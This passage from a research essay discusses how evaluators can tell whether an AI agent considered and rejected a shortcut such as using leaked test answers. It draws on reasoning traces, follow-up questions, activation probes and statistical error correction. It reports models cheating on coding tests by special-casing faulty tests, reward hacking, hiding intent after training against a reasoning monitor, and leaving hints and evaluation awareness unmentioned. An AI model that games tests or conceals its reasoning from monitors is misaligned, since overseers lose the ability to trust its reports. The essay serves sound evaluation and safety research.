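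An evaluator could adapt this test to an agent that doesn't use the leaked answers. Suppose the evaluator plants incorrect answers, and the agent often gives them when forced to respond early but not when allowed to finish. The leak must then have affected the agent's computation at some stage, even if the trace never mentions it. This would not prove that the agent saw looking up the answers as an option, and demanding an immediate answer may make the agent more likely to use the leak.

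Sometimes a trace doesn't show what a model considered because the evaluator can't see the reasoning. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 52 runs by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case, and they didn't mention this in any of them until Ghosh asked for a report. But they had mostly written no visible text, and the record didn't include their private reasoning. Ozer and Nti likewise received only summaries of the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they treat their awareness figures for these models as minimums.

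Training can make models less likely to mention options they considered. Ghosh cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of cases of two coding exploits, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. But when the model was trained too strongly against the monitor, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. This is a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. A penalty for any mention of a shortcut would also discourage an agent from writing that it had considered B and decided against it.

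A prompt can instead add a topic to the trace without changing behaviour much. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review their changes. Neither DeepSeek V4 Pro nor Qwen3.7-Plus cheated much less, but among cheating runs, the share in which the model considered whether someone would notice rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen.

We don't know how often agents mention a shortcut they reject. They may mention it less often than one they take, because carrying out a plan requires more thought than dismissing it. Or they may mention it more often, because a refusal reflects well on them.

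If traces mention rejected shortcuts less often than shortcuts taken, a trace that doesn't mention B is weaker evidence that the agent never considered it. Suppose the test-score agent considers B in 200 of 1,000 runs, uses it in 20 and declines it in 180. Among the 980 runs in which it doesn't use B, the chance that it considered B is about 18%. If traces mentioned rejected shortcuts 72% of the time, as Thaman's did for shortcuts taken, the chance would fall to 6% when a trace didn't mention B. If traces mentioned them only 25% of the time, it would fall to 14%.

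A clear mention of B is more informative. If the agent explicitly considers and rejects B in 45 traces and uses it in another 20 runs, it considered B in at least 65 runs, or 6.5%. This assumes that the evaluator has allowed for errors in reading the traces and excluded any in which the agent merely repeats a rule from its prompt.

### Asking the agent afterwards

If the trace does not mention an option, the evaluator can ask the agent what it considered. Ghosh's results make this look promising. After each task, Ghosh asked the agent what it had changed, why, and whether there was anything else the user should know. In all 55 runs in which a Claude model had cheated, it disclosed the special case, although the question did not mention cheating.

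However, these agents could still see the whole conversation, including their own code, so they could find the special case by reading the code, without remembering why they wrote it. An option that an agent never used leaves no such evidence. If the agent can no longer see its earlier reasoning, it can only guess what it considered, much as an outside reader of the transcript would.

A direct question about B makes this worse because it gives the agent the idea. After reading "Did you consider looking up the leaked answers?", the agent may find it plausible that any capable agent would have thought of B. Suppose the agent considered B in 200 of 1,000 runs and correctly says so each time, but also says yes in 30% of the other 800. It will then report having considered B in 440 runs, more than twice the true number.

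The agent may also deny having considered an option it disapproves of, as shoppers seem to do. Its stated attitude to cheating is a poor guide to whether it considered cheating. When Ozer and Nti described 200 workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, it rejected the shortcut in all of them, then cheated in 86% of their programming tasks.

Asking a model the same question again can change its answer. Ozer and Nti gave models a questionnaire about choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later. In a fresh conversation, telling the models to imagine they were under pressure made them 2.8 times as impatient by a standard measure. When the instruction followed a first set of answers in the same conversation, they became 12.6 times as impatient. Ozer and Nti conclude that models interpret a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An evaluator who asks "Are you sure you never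 thought of the leaked answers?" may get a confession for the same reason.

It is therefore better to ask each question in a separate copy of the finished run, and to use both open and direct questions. Even an open question can add options, because an agent asked to list what it considered may start searching for ideas and include some it did not consider during the run.

The evaluator can estimate how often the direct question prompts a false claim to have considered B by asking it of copies of the agent that haven't started work. If 30% of these copies claim to have already considered the leaked answers, the question itself must be producing those claims. The rate could be higher at the end of a real run, since a long transcript contains more points where the agent might plausibly have had the idea.

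## Can internal activations show that an unchosen option was represented?

An agent that never mentions the leaked answers may still have represented them in its activations. Neuroscientists have similarly looked for unchosen options in brain activity. In the rat experiment described earlier, Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Different cells there respond to different places, so the researchers could translate the activity into positions along the paths ahead.

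The rats' behaviour would have been weaker evidence than the recordings. Rats often pause at junctions and turn towards each path, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. But as *Before the Choice* points out, a rat may represent what lies ahead without pausing, and a pause can have several causes. With a language model, researchers can also change an activation, rerun the model from the same point and see whether its output changes.

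### Two rhymes, only one of them written

In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that roughly correspond to recognisable concepts. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

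Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line, so that representation helped determine what the model wrote. Decoding alone could not have shown this, because the activations might carry traces of many words that rhyme with "grab it", none of which the model uses. The intervention worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model was using the plan there.

The evidence about "habit", the word the model did not choose, is a little less direct. Suppressing "rabbit" shows that "rabbit" had an effect, but "habit" may have had none until "rabbit" was suppressed, as one would expect of a second choice. The model could also have started representing "habit" only after the suppression, but this is less likely because the features for "habit" were already active.

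Other models may write the same rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for saying a model is planning a later word. First, a feature must encode the word before the model writes it. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the planned word from the output. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems to have improvised.

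On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent represents its options in advance just because another model does, or because the same agent did on a different task. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

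Nainani and colleagues' conditions apply to words the model later writes. An evaluator can't use them unchanged for an option the agent does not take, because there is nothing to remove from the output.

### Information about an unused path

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked directly for alternatives that a model did not use. They trained small language models to find a path between two points in a network. Each prompt listed the network's connections in random order and contained two correct paths and one decoy that did not solve the problem, with no intermediate points shared among the three. For the prompts that the model solved, they tested whether its activations before it began to answer contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

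They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))], summed over every pair of values x and y

Here p(x, y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose X and Y each have two equally likely values. If they are unrelated, each of the four pairs occurs 25% of the time, every ratio in the formula is 1, and the mutual information is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If each value of X always goes with the same value of Y, two pairs occur 50% of the time and the others never occur. The ratio for the pairs that occur is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, so with base-2 logarithms the mutual information is 1 bit.

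Raw activations have too many numbers for this calculation, so the researchers trained a second network to compress the activations for each prompt into one code from a fixed list, and did the same for each path. They could then count how often prompt codes and path codes occurred together.

| Path length | Training | Information about unused path ÷ information about decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
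| 4 points | Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points | Predict the next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | Predict several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models retained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The decoy is a good control because its connections were also in the prompt, so merely storing the prompt would not favour either path. But the ratios do not show that the models compared the two correct paths. A model may work out which points lead to the goal to find any path, and the information about the second path could be left over from that step. The researchers did not suppress this information to test whether it affected the answer.

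The ratios are also averages over many prompts, so they cannot show whether a model represented the alternative in a particular run. We need to know this for each of the test-score agent's 980 runs without the lookup (option B).

### Three attempts to read the route not taken

*Before the Choice* reports three attempts to find an unchosen route in the activations of one model, Gemma-4-31B. The model read a description of a small network with two possible first moves and had to pick the one that led to the larger reward. The researcher did not probe three other models that failed an initial check of whether they could do the task, because failing to find an unchosen route in a model that is guessing would mean little.

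In the first attempt, each route had four steps. Using the model's activations from just before the model answered, a probe had to identify the second state on the unchosen route from six candidates. The researcher tested the probe on 293 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different unchosen routes but the same best first move, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both. Guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%.

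The researcher registered the method and the pass mark in advance and ran the final test once. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of pairs. A simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, succeeded in 19.5%. Even a probe that scored 15%, five times the rate expected from guessing, would have shown only what a reader could work out more accurately from the prompt.

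An earlier version of the task was even easier to solve without activations. The target was the final state on the unchosen route, which in all 300 pilot networks was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

The 2.0% score is weak evidence about whether the model represented the unchosen route, because the probe could not reliably identify the first state on the *chosen* route either. The probe represented each candidate state by a fixed description of its label, taken out of context. The second attempt instead used the model's activations at the point where it read each label, and correctly identified the unchosen state in about 69% of pairs.

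But the networks had only two states at the second step, one on each route. A decoder could therefore find the chosen state and pick the other. A control that did this succeeded in 81.8% of pairs, better than the probe. The activations may have contained separate information about the unchosen state, but the experiment could not show it. A probe for the test-score agent could have the same problem. If an evaluator trains it to identify which of two methods the agent rejected, it can output "B" by detecting that the agent is about to use the ordinary method (A).

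For the third attempt, the researcher changed the networks so that elimination would not work. The unchosen route split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two networks in each pair differed in which continuation led to the reward, but had the same labels, chosen route and best first move. The lines that differed came after both candidate labels, so the model's activations at those labels were identical in the two networks. A decoder given only those activations and the choice would therefore give the same answer for both networks, and that answer would be right for only one of them.

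This also changed the chance level. An uninformative probe that always gives opposite answers for the two networks will get both right half the time, not a quarter. The researcher therefore scored each network separately against 50%.

The probe scored 47.9% at first, but it failed a positive control, a test on something the activations should contain. It identified the first state on the chosen route only 39.9% of the time, below the required 80%. With more training data and a different layer of the model, it passed this control with 88.6% and identified the continuation of the chosen route 75.6% of the time. It scored 52.1% on the unchosen continuation. A probe with no information would score at least that high about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

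### What the null result rules out

A null result from a probe that has passed its controls is more informative than one from a probe that has not. In the third attempt, the 95% interval for the probe's score on the unchosen continuation was 48.0% to 55.7%. The score should have been much higher if the unchosen continuation were as easy to read as the chosen one. But the scores for the two continuations come from somewhat different sets of networks, so the gap between them only weakly suggests that models represent rejected routes less clearly.

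The model may have represented the unchosen route despite this result, because the probe read only one layer at one position and could detect only certain kinds of pattern. When the researcher moved the lines that differed ahead of the candidate labels, the same kind of probe scored 70.3%, so some information about the unchosen continuation was available in that condition. The model may have picked up that information by simply reading the network, without following the route through.

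A small effect could also have gone undetected. If the probe's true accuracy was 52%, a new test with 600 families of networks would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage over guessing. The researcher decided not to run that test.

The model may also not have needed to represent the route it rejected. It could have found the largest reward in the prompt and traced the connections back to the right first move. Similarly, an agent with a good ordinary method may never work out what looking up leaked answers would achieve.

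Whether a probe detects an unchosen option can depend on the kind of probe and when the activations are measured. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a simple grid towards a goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid and the agent's plans for several moves ahead. The model encoded the map non-linearly, so a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, could have missed it. The activations contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. An evaluator who measures activations only when the agent acts may therefore miss an option that the agent represented earlier and dropped.

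### A test for the leaked answers

The maze and network experiments put every route in the prompt, but the test-score agent may have to think of B unaided, which makes a successful decoding easier to interpret. If nothing in the prompt or on the screen mentions leaked answers, the probe cannot be picking up the idea from the text. It could still be detecting something broader, such as a general association between tests and cheating, so the evaluator needs several controls.

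The first is a positive control. The evaluator could train the probe on runs where the agent used B and similar runs where it could not have considered B, then check it on new runs of both kinds. Suppose it detects B in 80% of the runs where the agent was about to use it, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the runs where B was impossible. If it then detects B in 24% of ordinary runs:

consideration probability = (24% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 20%

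This assumes that B is as easy to detect when the agent rejects it as when the agent uses it. The probe in *Before the Choice* read chosen continuations better than unchosen ones, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If the probe detects only 40% of rejected lookups, and the agent uses B so rarely that those runs make little difference, the same 24% implies a consideration probability of about 47%. The evaluator should therefore include runs where the agent considered B and clearly rejected it. Reasoning traces that explicitly reject B can identify some of these runs, but a probe trained on them may miss rejections that the agent never wrote down.

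The prompt also needs a matched version without the option. A probe may respond to a filename such as "answers_old" whether or not the agent sees opening the file as an option. The evaluator could compare three versions of the same run, in which the file is readable, described as permanently locked, or replaced by a harmless file with a similar name. A probe that responds equally to the readable and locked files is probably detecting the topic of leaked answers. If it responds much more to the readable file, it is more likely to be detecting the option, although it could also be detecting the description of the lock. Rewording that description would help to check this.

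Comparing the probe with a baseline given only the prompt and the agent's choice shows how much the probe adds. The baseline should have as much training data as the probe and enough flexibility to learn any shortcuts, because a weak baseline can easily make the probe seem to add more than it does. In one analysis in *Before the Choice*, a control with as many adjustable parameters as the probe scored 40.3%, while a simpler linear control scored 57.1%.

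Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that the activations contain information about B. To learn whether that information affects what the agent does, the evaluator has to intervene, and can do so in at least three ways.

Suppressing the representation of B is the most obvious intervention, but often the least useful. If the agent considered B and preferred A, suppressing B should leave its choice unchanged, just as it would if the agent had never considered B. A change in the choice would be informative. For example, an agent that stops work to report the leak might carry on with A once the evaluator suppresses B.

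Suppressing the agent's plan to use A is closer to what the Anthropic researchers did with "rabbit". The evaluator could copy runs just before the agent commits, suppress A in the copies, and compare the copies where the probe had detected B with those where it had not. If the agent uses B much more often in the first group, the probe was probably detecting a real alternative. If it uses B equally often in both groups, it may be thinking of B only after losing A. An agent that considered B but objects to cheating should report failure (option C) instead, so this test may miss cases where the agent's restraint is firmest.

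The evaluator could also strengthen the representation of B in runs where the probe did not detect it. This would cue the agent without adding text that it could take as permission or a trap. But the intervention may push the agent into the action instead of just bringing it to mind. When the Anthropic researchers inserted a planned word into 25 unrelated poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, even when the resulting poem was strange. Testing the intervention on the harmless practice problems would show how strongly it generally pushes the agent to act, but not whether the push is equally strong for B.

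Strong interventions can also make a model produce nonsense. Nainani and colleagues put these cases in a separate "can't say" category, along with cases where the planned word was already in the prompt. An evaluator should do the same, because an agent that stops functioning after an intervention has not revealed a preference.

### Turning activations into text

An evaluator must think of B before building a probe for it. Newer tools produce open-ended descriptions of a model's activations, which could reveal an option that nobody was looking for.

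*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, developed at Anthropic. It uses two models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

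This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions reflected anything in the model. They returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, but it shows that the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice of rhyme.

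The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions in the text.

In the case of the leaked answers, the model that writes the descriptions could mention them just because they fit the theme of an agent taking a test. It started as a copy of a capable language model, so it has presumably learned that people sometimes cheat on tests. The evaluator would have to count how often the descriptions mention looking up the answers in matched runs where no leaked file exists, and treat any mention as a lead to follow up with a probe or an intervention.

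Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also used the tool to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so they checked whether the tool's descriptions changed as they should. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for artificial evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. An evaluator could validate a measure of consideration in the same way, by checking that it rises after a clear mention of B and falls when B is impossible.

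Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging how small changes in activations affect later ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research round-up, reports that the lens identifies a sparse set of concepts that the model can put into words and that causally affect its multi-step reasoning. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on an improved version, which fits separate calculations to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

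These tools are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trace of a model like these doesn't mention B, that is weaker evidence that the model never thought of B.

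Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking complete explanations of neural networks to building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that the company runs in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The closest published figures on unspoken considerations are about a model's awareness of being graded. They come from Anthropic's (2026) system card, a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the card, interpretability tools found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of cheating the grader was high. The model almost never wrote about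 this awareness. In 6% of episodes, the awareness was actively exploitative. It affected how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

A model can know that a program will grade its work without thinking of any way to cheat it, so the 24% is not a consideration probability. To find evidence of restraint, an evaluator would need to identify the episodes in which the model thought of a particular exploit and decided against it, and even the 6% does not separate those episodes from the rest.

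## How can several imperfect measurements be combined?

Traces, probes and cues can all mislead, but for different reasons, so an evaluator can often learn more by combining them than by using only the best one. Researchers who study human choices have a similar problem with surveys and purchase records. They often treat consideration as a hidden variable that affects several things they can observe.

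### Surveys and purchases as clues to a hidden set

*Stated consideration and attribute thresholds in mode choice models* (Capurso, Hess and Dekker, 2021) treats people's survey answers about what they considered as a result of hidden consideration, not as a cause of their choices. It does this because the answers may not match what people actually considered, and because how much people like an option may affect both their answers and their choices. The study surveyed 209 travellers on the route between Rome and Milan, who had seven ways to travel. In the model, each traveller has hidden limits on time and cost. These limits affect hidden consideration, which affects both the survey answer and the choice. Travellers' stated limits were only a rough guide, since 15% of choices broke the stated time limit and 9% broke the stated cost limit.

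van Nierop, Paap and colleagues (2005), in *Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data*, tested whether purchases alone can reveal what people considered. In their model, each brand has a hidden score that depends on its shelf space, its displays and the shopper's past consideration. Brands that score above zero enter the consideration set, and the shopper buys the one they value most. To estimate the model, a computer repeatedly draws possible consideration sets that fit the purchases.

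The researchers had 55 students buy laundry detergent from an on-screen shelf ten times and rate how seriously they had considered each brand. They estimated the consideration sets from 416 of the purchases, without using the ratings. Across six brands, the estimates agreed with the ratings in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for always guessing "not considered".

The researchers' conclusion that choices alone can reliably reveal consideration sets seems too optimistic for options that people did not take. The model found 589 of the 861 cases in which a student reported considering a brand, but it automatically counts every purchased brand as considered. If the students reported considering everything they bought, the model found only 173 of the 445 cases (39%) in which they considered a brand but did not buy it. Those cases are the closest equivalent to an agent that notices the leaked answers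 (option B) and does not use them.

Combining the ratings with the purchases is more informative. Students considered Arm & Hammer and Bold about equally often (20% and 23%), but Arm & Hammer's share of purchases was 56% of its consideration rate, compared with 20% for Bold. Van Nierop, Bronnenberg and colleagues (2010) also found, in the published version of the paper, which has the same title, that consideration of different brands was related, mainly because shoppers differed from one another. An agent's runs may differ in a similar way, with much more exploration in some than in others.

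Sometimes people choose an option that they said they had not considered. *The value of consideration data in a discrete choice experiment* (Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek, 2022) reports that some researchers ignore the survey answers when this happens, and others delete the inconsistent observations. Assele and colleagues keep both the choices and the survey answers, and allow for inconsistencies between them. In their simulations, the survey answers barely improved estimates of average preferences. The answers could still be valuable to an evaluator, who mainly wants to know how often the agent considers B.

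For the test-score agent, a run is inconsistent if the agent uses B but its trace gives no sign that it noticed B. These runs are worth keeping because they show how often the traces fail to reveal that the agent noticed B. If the traces mention B in 14 of the 20 runs in which the agent used it, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%.

A model can also predict choices well even if it doesn't correctly separate consideration from preference. *Consider or Choose?* found that a model in which people pick at random from the options they consider predicted real choices about as well as more advanced models.

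### Correcting a trace reader's mistakes

Suppose a language model reads the traces of the 980 runs that did not use B, and flags 20% of them (196 runs) as showing that the agent noticed B. This trace reader can miss real cases and raise false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of runs it flags when the agent did notice B. Its specificity is the share it leaves unflagged when the agent did not. Therefore:

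flag rate = sensitivity × share noticed + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share noticed)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

share noticed = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. That is 226 of the 980 runs. If the agent also noticed B in all 20 runs that used it, it noticed B in 246 runs and used it in about 8% of them. The answer depends heavily on the sensitivity:

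| Sensitivity | Noticed B, among runs that did not use it | Number of those runs | Used B, among all runs that noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 173 | 10% |
| 70% | 23% | 226 | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 327 | 6% |
| 20% | 100% | 980 | 2% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction when a language model grades another model's answers. They estimate the two error rates from examples that people have labelled, and give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of examples. With 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the 23% estimate would run from about 15% to 30%. Uncertainty about specificity would widen this interval more than uncertainty about sensitivity, because in most runs the agent did not notice B. The evaluator should therefore label more runs of that kind.

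False alarms can matter even more when noticing is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. If the specificity for the test-score agent were 80% instead of 95%, all 196 flags could be false alarms.

### When noticing leaves no text

People can check whether a model answered a maths question correctly, but they cannot check whether an agent noticed B if its trace doesn't mention B. If the evaluator measures sensitivity only on runs whose traces do mention it, the result shows how well the trace reader finds written evidence, but it excludes runs in which the agent noticed B and didn't write about it.

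The 20 runs that used B avoid this problem, because the agent must have noticed B at least minimally. A sensitivity of 70% is plausible for such runs, since 72% of Thaman's shortcut episodes contained explicit rationales. But agents vary, and in *BAITBENCH* Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in nearly half of the runs where it exploited the shortcut.

Sensitivity also depends on which text the trace reader sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models hints and checked whether they acknowledged them. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the cases in which a hint influenced a model contained no acknowledgement in either the trace or the answer, so reading both still misses some cases.

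All these figures come from runs in which the agent used a shortcut or was influenced by a hint, not from runs in which it rejected an option. *Statistical properties of consideration sets* (Carson and Louviere, 2014) points out that consumers typically do not report options they were unlikely to choose. If agents do the same, sensitivity will be lower for rejected options.

Planting a cue may help, because the evaluator then knows that B was in the prompt. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The responses mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials with 11 models. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, the answer was yes in 99.4% of trials.

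If the models noticed nearly every hint, their written reasoning had a sensitivity of only about 21%. With that sensitivity, a flag rate of 20% could mean that the test-score agent noticed B in almost every run. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so a model could have overlooked it at first and found it by rereading the question. If that happened, the true sensitivity was higher than 21%. Runs with a planted cue therefore give a lower limit on sensitivity, as long as false alarms are rare.

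Even that limit may not apply to runs without the cue. An agent that reads about leaked answers may repeat the words in its trace, whereas an agent that thinks of them unaided may dismiss the idea without writing it down. Asking agents to report everything they notice also changes the measurement. When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control trials without hints. The detection method searched for words such as "hint", so it could have counted a statement that there were no hints as a report of one.

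Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how large the error is when the calibration runs differ from the runs of interest:

error in the estimated share = [share noticed × (actual sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) + share not noticed × (assumed specificity − actual specificity)] ÷ (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1)

Suppose the trace reader has a sensitivity of 70% in the calibration runs but only 50% in runs where the agent rejects B. If the agent noticed B in a third of the 980 runs, the error in the corrected estimate is 0.33 × (0.50 − 0.70) ÷ 0.65, or about −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 23% instead of 33%.

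Such differences can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three automatic judges of web-browsing agents, in which sensitivity was 84% to 88% for the shortest third of runs but 18% to 48% for the longest. Length may not be the only cause, but an evaluator should calibrate on runs of similar length. If no comparable runs exist, the evaluator should report a range instead of a single figure. For example, suppose that 20% of runs are too long to calibrate, and that the runs in the rest where the agent noticed B make up 18% of all runs. The overall rate is then between 18%, if the agent noticed B in none of the long runs, and 38%, if it noticed B in all of them.

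When people can see the right answer, Ameur and colleagues prefer to have them check a random sample of runs. A statistical model predicts the label for every run, and the checked runs are used to correct its errors, with more weight on runs that were less likely to be sampled. In simulations with four agents, this kept the error below 0.3 percentage points, while a single correction for all the agents was off by up to 24.5 points. For the test-score agent, random checks would correct the trace reader's misreadings, but people reading the same traces would still miss cases where the agent noticed the option without writing about it.

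For the same reason, a lack of flags is not reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that a near-zero rate from a judge that misses most cases provides almost no information about the true rate.

### Can several readers replace the missing labels?

In principle, an evaluator can estimate error rates without knowing the truth about any run, by studying how often measurements agree. This requires at least three measurements. Suppose the evaluator has only two, a trace reader and a probe of the agent's activations. The results give three independent numbers, which are how often each one flags B and how often both do. But there are five unknowns: the share of runs in which the agent noticed B, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measurement. Adding a third measurement, such as a question put to a copy of the agent after the run, gives seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

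Ameur and colleagues show that three measurements are enough to estimate how often the agent noticed B, if each is informative and their errors are independent once we know whether the agent noticed B. But the measurements provide only seven numbers for seven unknowns, so they can't also test the independence assumption. That assumption could easily fail here, because a fleeting thought of B may be hard for all three measurements to detect. In one of their examples, assuming independence gives 50.2% when the true share is 52.5%. Allowing for the dependence that was present gives a range of 41% to 60%, and the evaluator needs outside evidence to know how much dependence to allow.

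Having one language model read each trace three times does not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how to infer a hidden category from repeated ratings, and models the correlation between those ratings. But for the test-score agent, all three readings use the same text, so the inferred category would probably be whether the trace appears to mention B rather than whether the agent noticed B.

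A probe is a better addition because it can respond to something the agent did not write. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that when researchers had full access to a model, probes were the best way to detect reliance on a hint in most tests. Detection carried over well to a new set of maths problems but not to new question-answering tasks, so a probe may need recalibrating when the task changes.

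With the Hui–Walter method, two measurements can be enough if the evaluator has two groups of runs in which the agent notices B at different rates. The method uses six observed frequencies to estimate six unknowns: the share noticed in each group and the two error rates of each measurement. It assumes that the two measurements err independently and that their error rates are the same in both groups. Using runs with and without a cue as the two groups may violate the second assumption, because the cue probably changes what the agent writes.

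*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on data where the truth was known. The estimates were close to the true rates of high income among men and women, but on breast cancer data the true rates fell outside the estimated intervals for both groups. An evaluator without true labels would not know which result to expect.

### Crossing a cue with the removal of A

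Experiments can provide information that no trace reader can. The most useful combination is to vary independently whether the task includes a neutral cue and whether the ordinary method (A) is available, which gives four versions of the task. In a fifth version, the evaluator tells the agent to look up the leaked answers, to check that it can.

Each version could have 1,000 randomly assigned runs, with placebo text in place of the cue or the closure of A when either is missing. In the ideal case, the cue brings B to mind in every run without changing its appeal, closing A changes only the agent's willingness to attempt B, and the instruction makes the agent attempt B every time. The table shows the resulting uptake of B for eight invented agents.

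| Agent | A open, no cue | A open, cue | A closed, no cue | A closed, cue | Told to use B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks of B, but always uses it then | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Always considers B and nearly always refuses | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Always considers B, but mostly as a last resort | 2% | 2% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Always attempts B, but rarely succeeds | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
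| Considers B in 20% of runs and usually refuses | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Considers B in 20% of runs, mostly as a last resort | 2% | 10% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Considers B in 40% of runs, usually refuses, and succeeds in half of its attempts | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| Always uses B if it thinks of it, and thinks of it much more often when A is closed | 2% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last agent departs from the ideal case because closing A also makes it more likely to notice B. An evaluator who removes A without also testing a cue would see uptake of B rise from 2% to 50% and could wrongly conclude that the agent prefers A, when it uses B every time it thinks of it. With both changes, the evaluator can estimate the consideration probability for each menu by dividing uptake without the cue by uptake with it. This gives 2% with A open and 50% with A closed.

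For the agent that considers B in 20% of runs and mostly uses it as a last resort, both divisions give 20% (2 ÷ 10 when A is open and 12 ÷ 60 when it is closed). The evaluator should compare these ratios rather than the differences in uptake, because the cue adds 8 percentage points when A is open and 48 when it is closed, even though it has the same effect on what the agent notices.

Closing A also makes the estimate more precise because the evaluator has more uses of B to count. With 1,000 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the consideration probability is about 12% to 32% with A open and 17% to 24% with A closed. The narrower interval applies to the original menu only if closing A does not change what the agent notices.

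### Results that remain ambiguous

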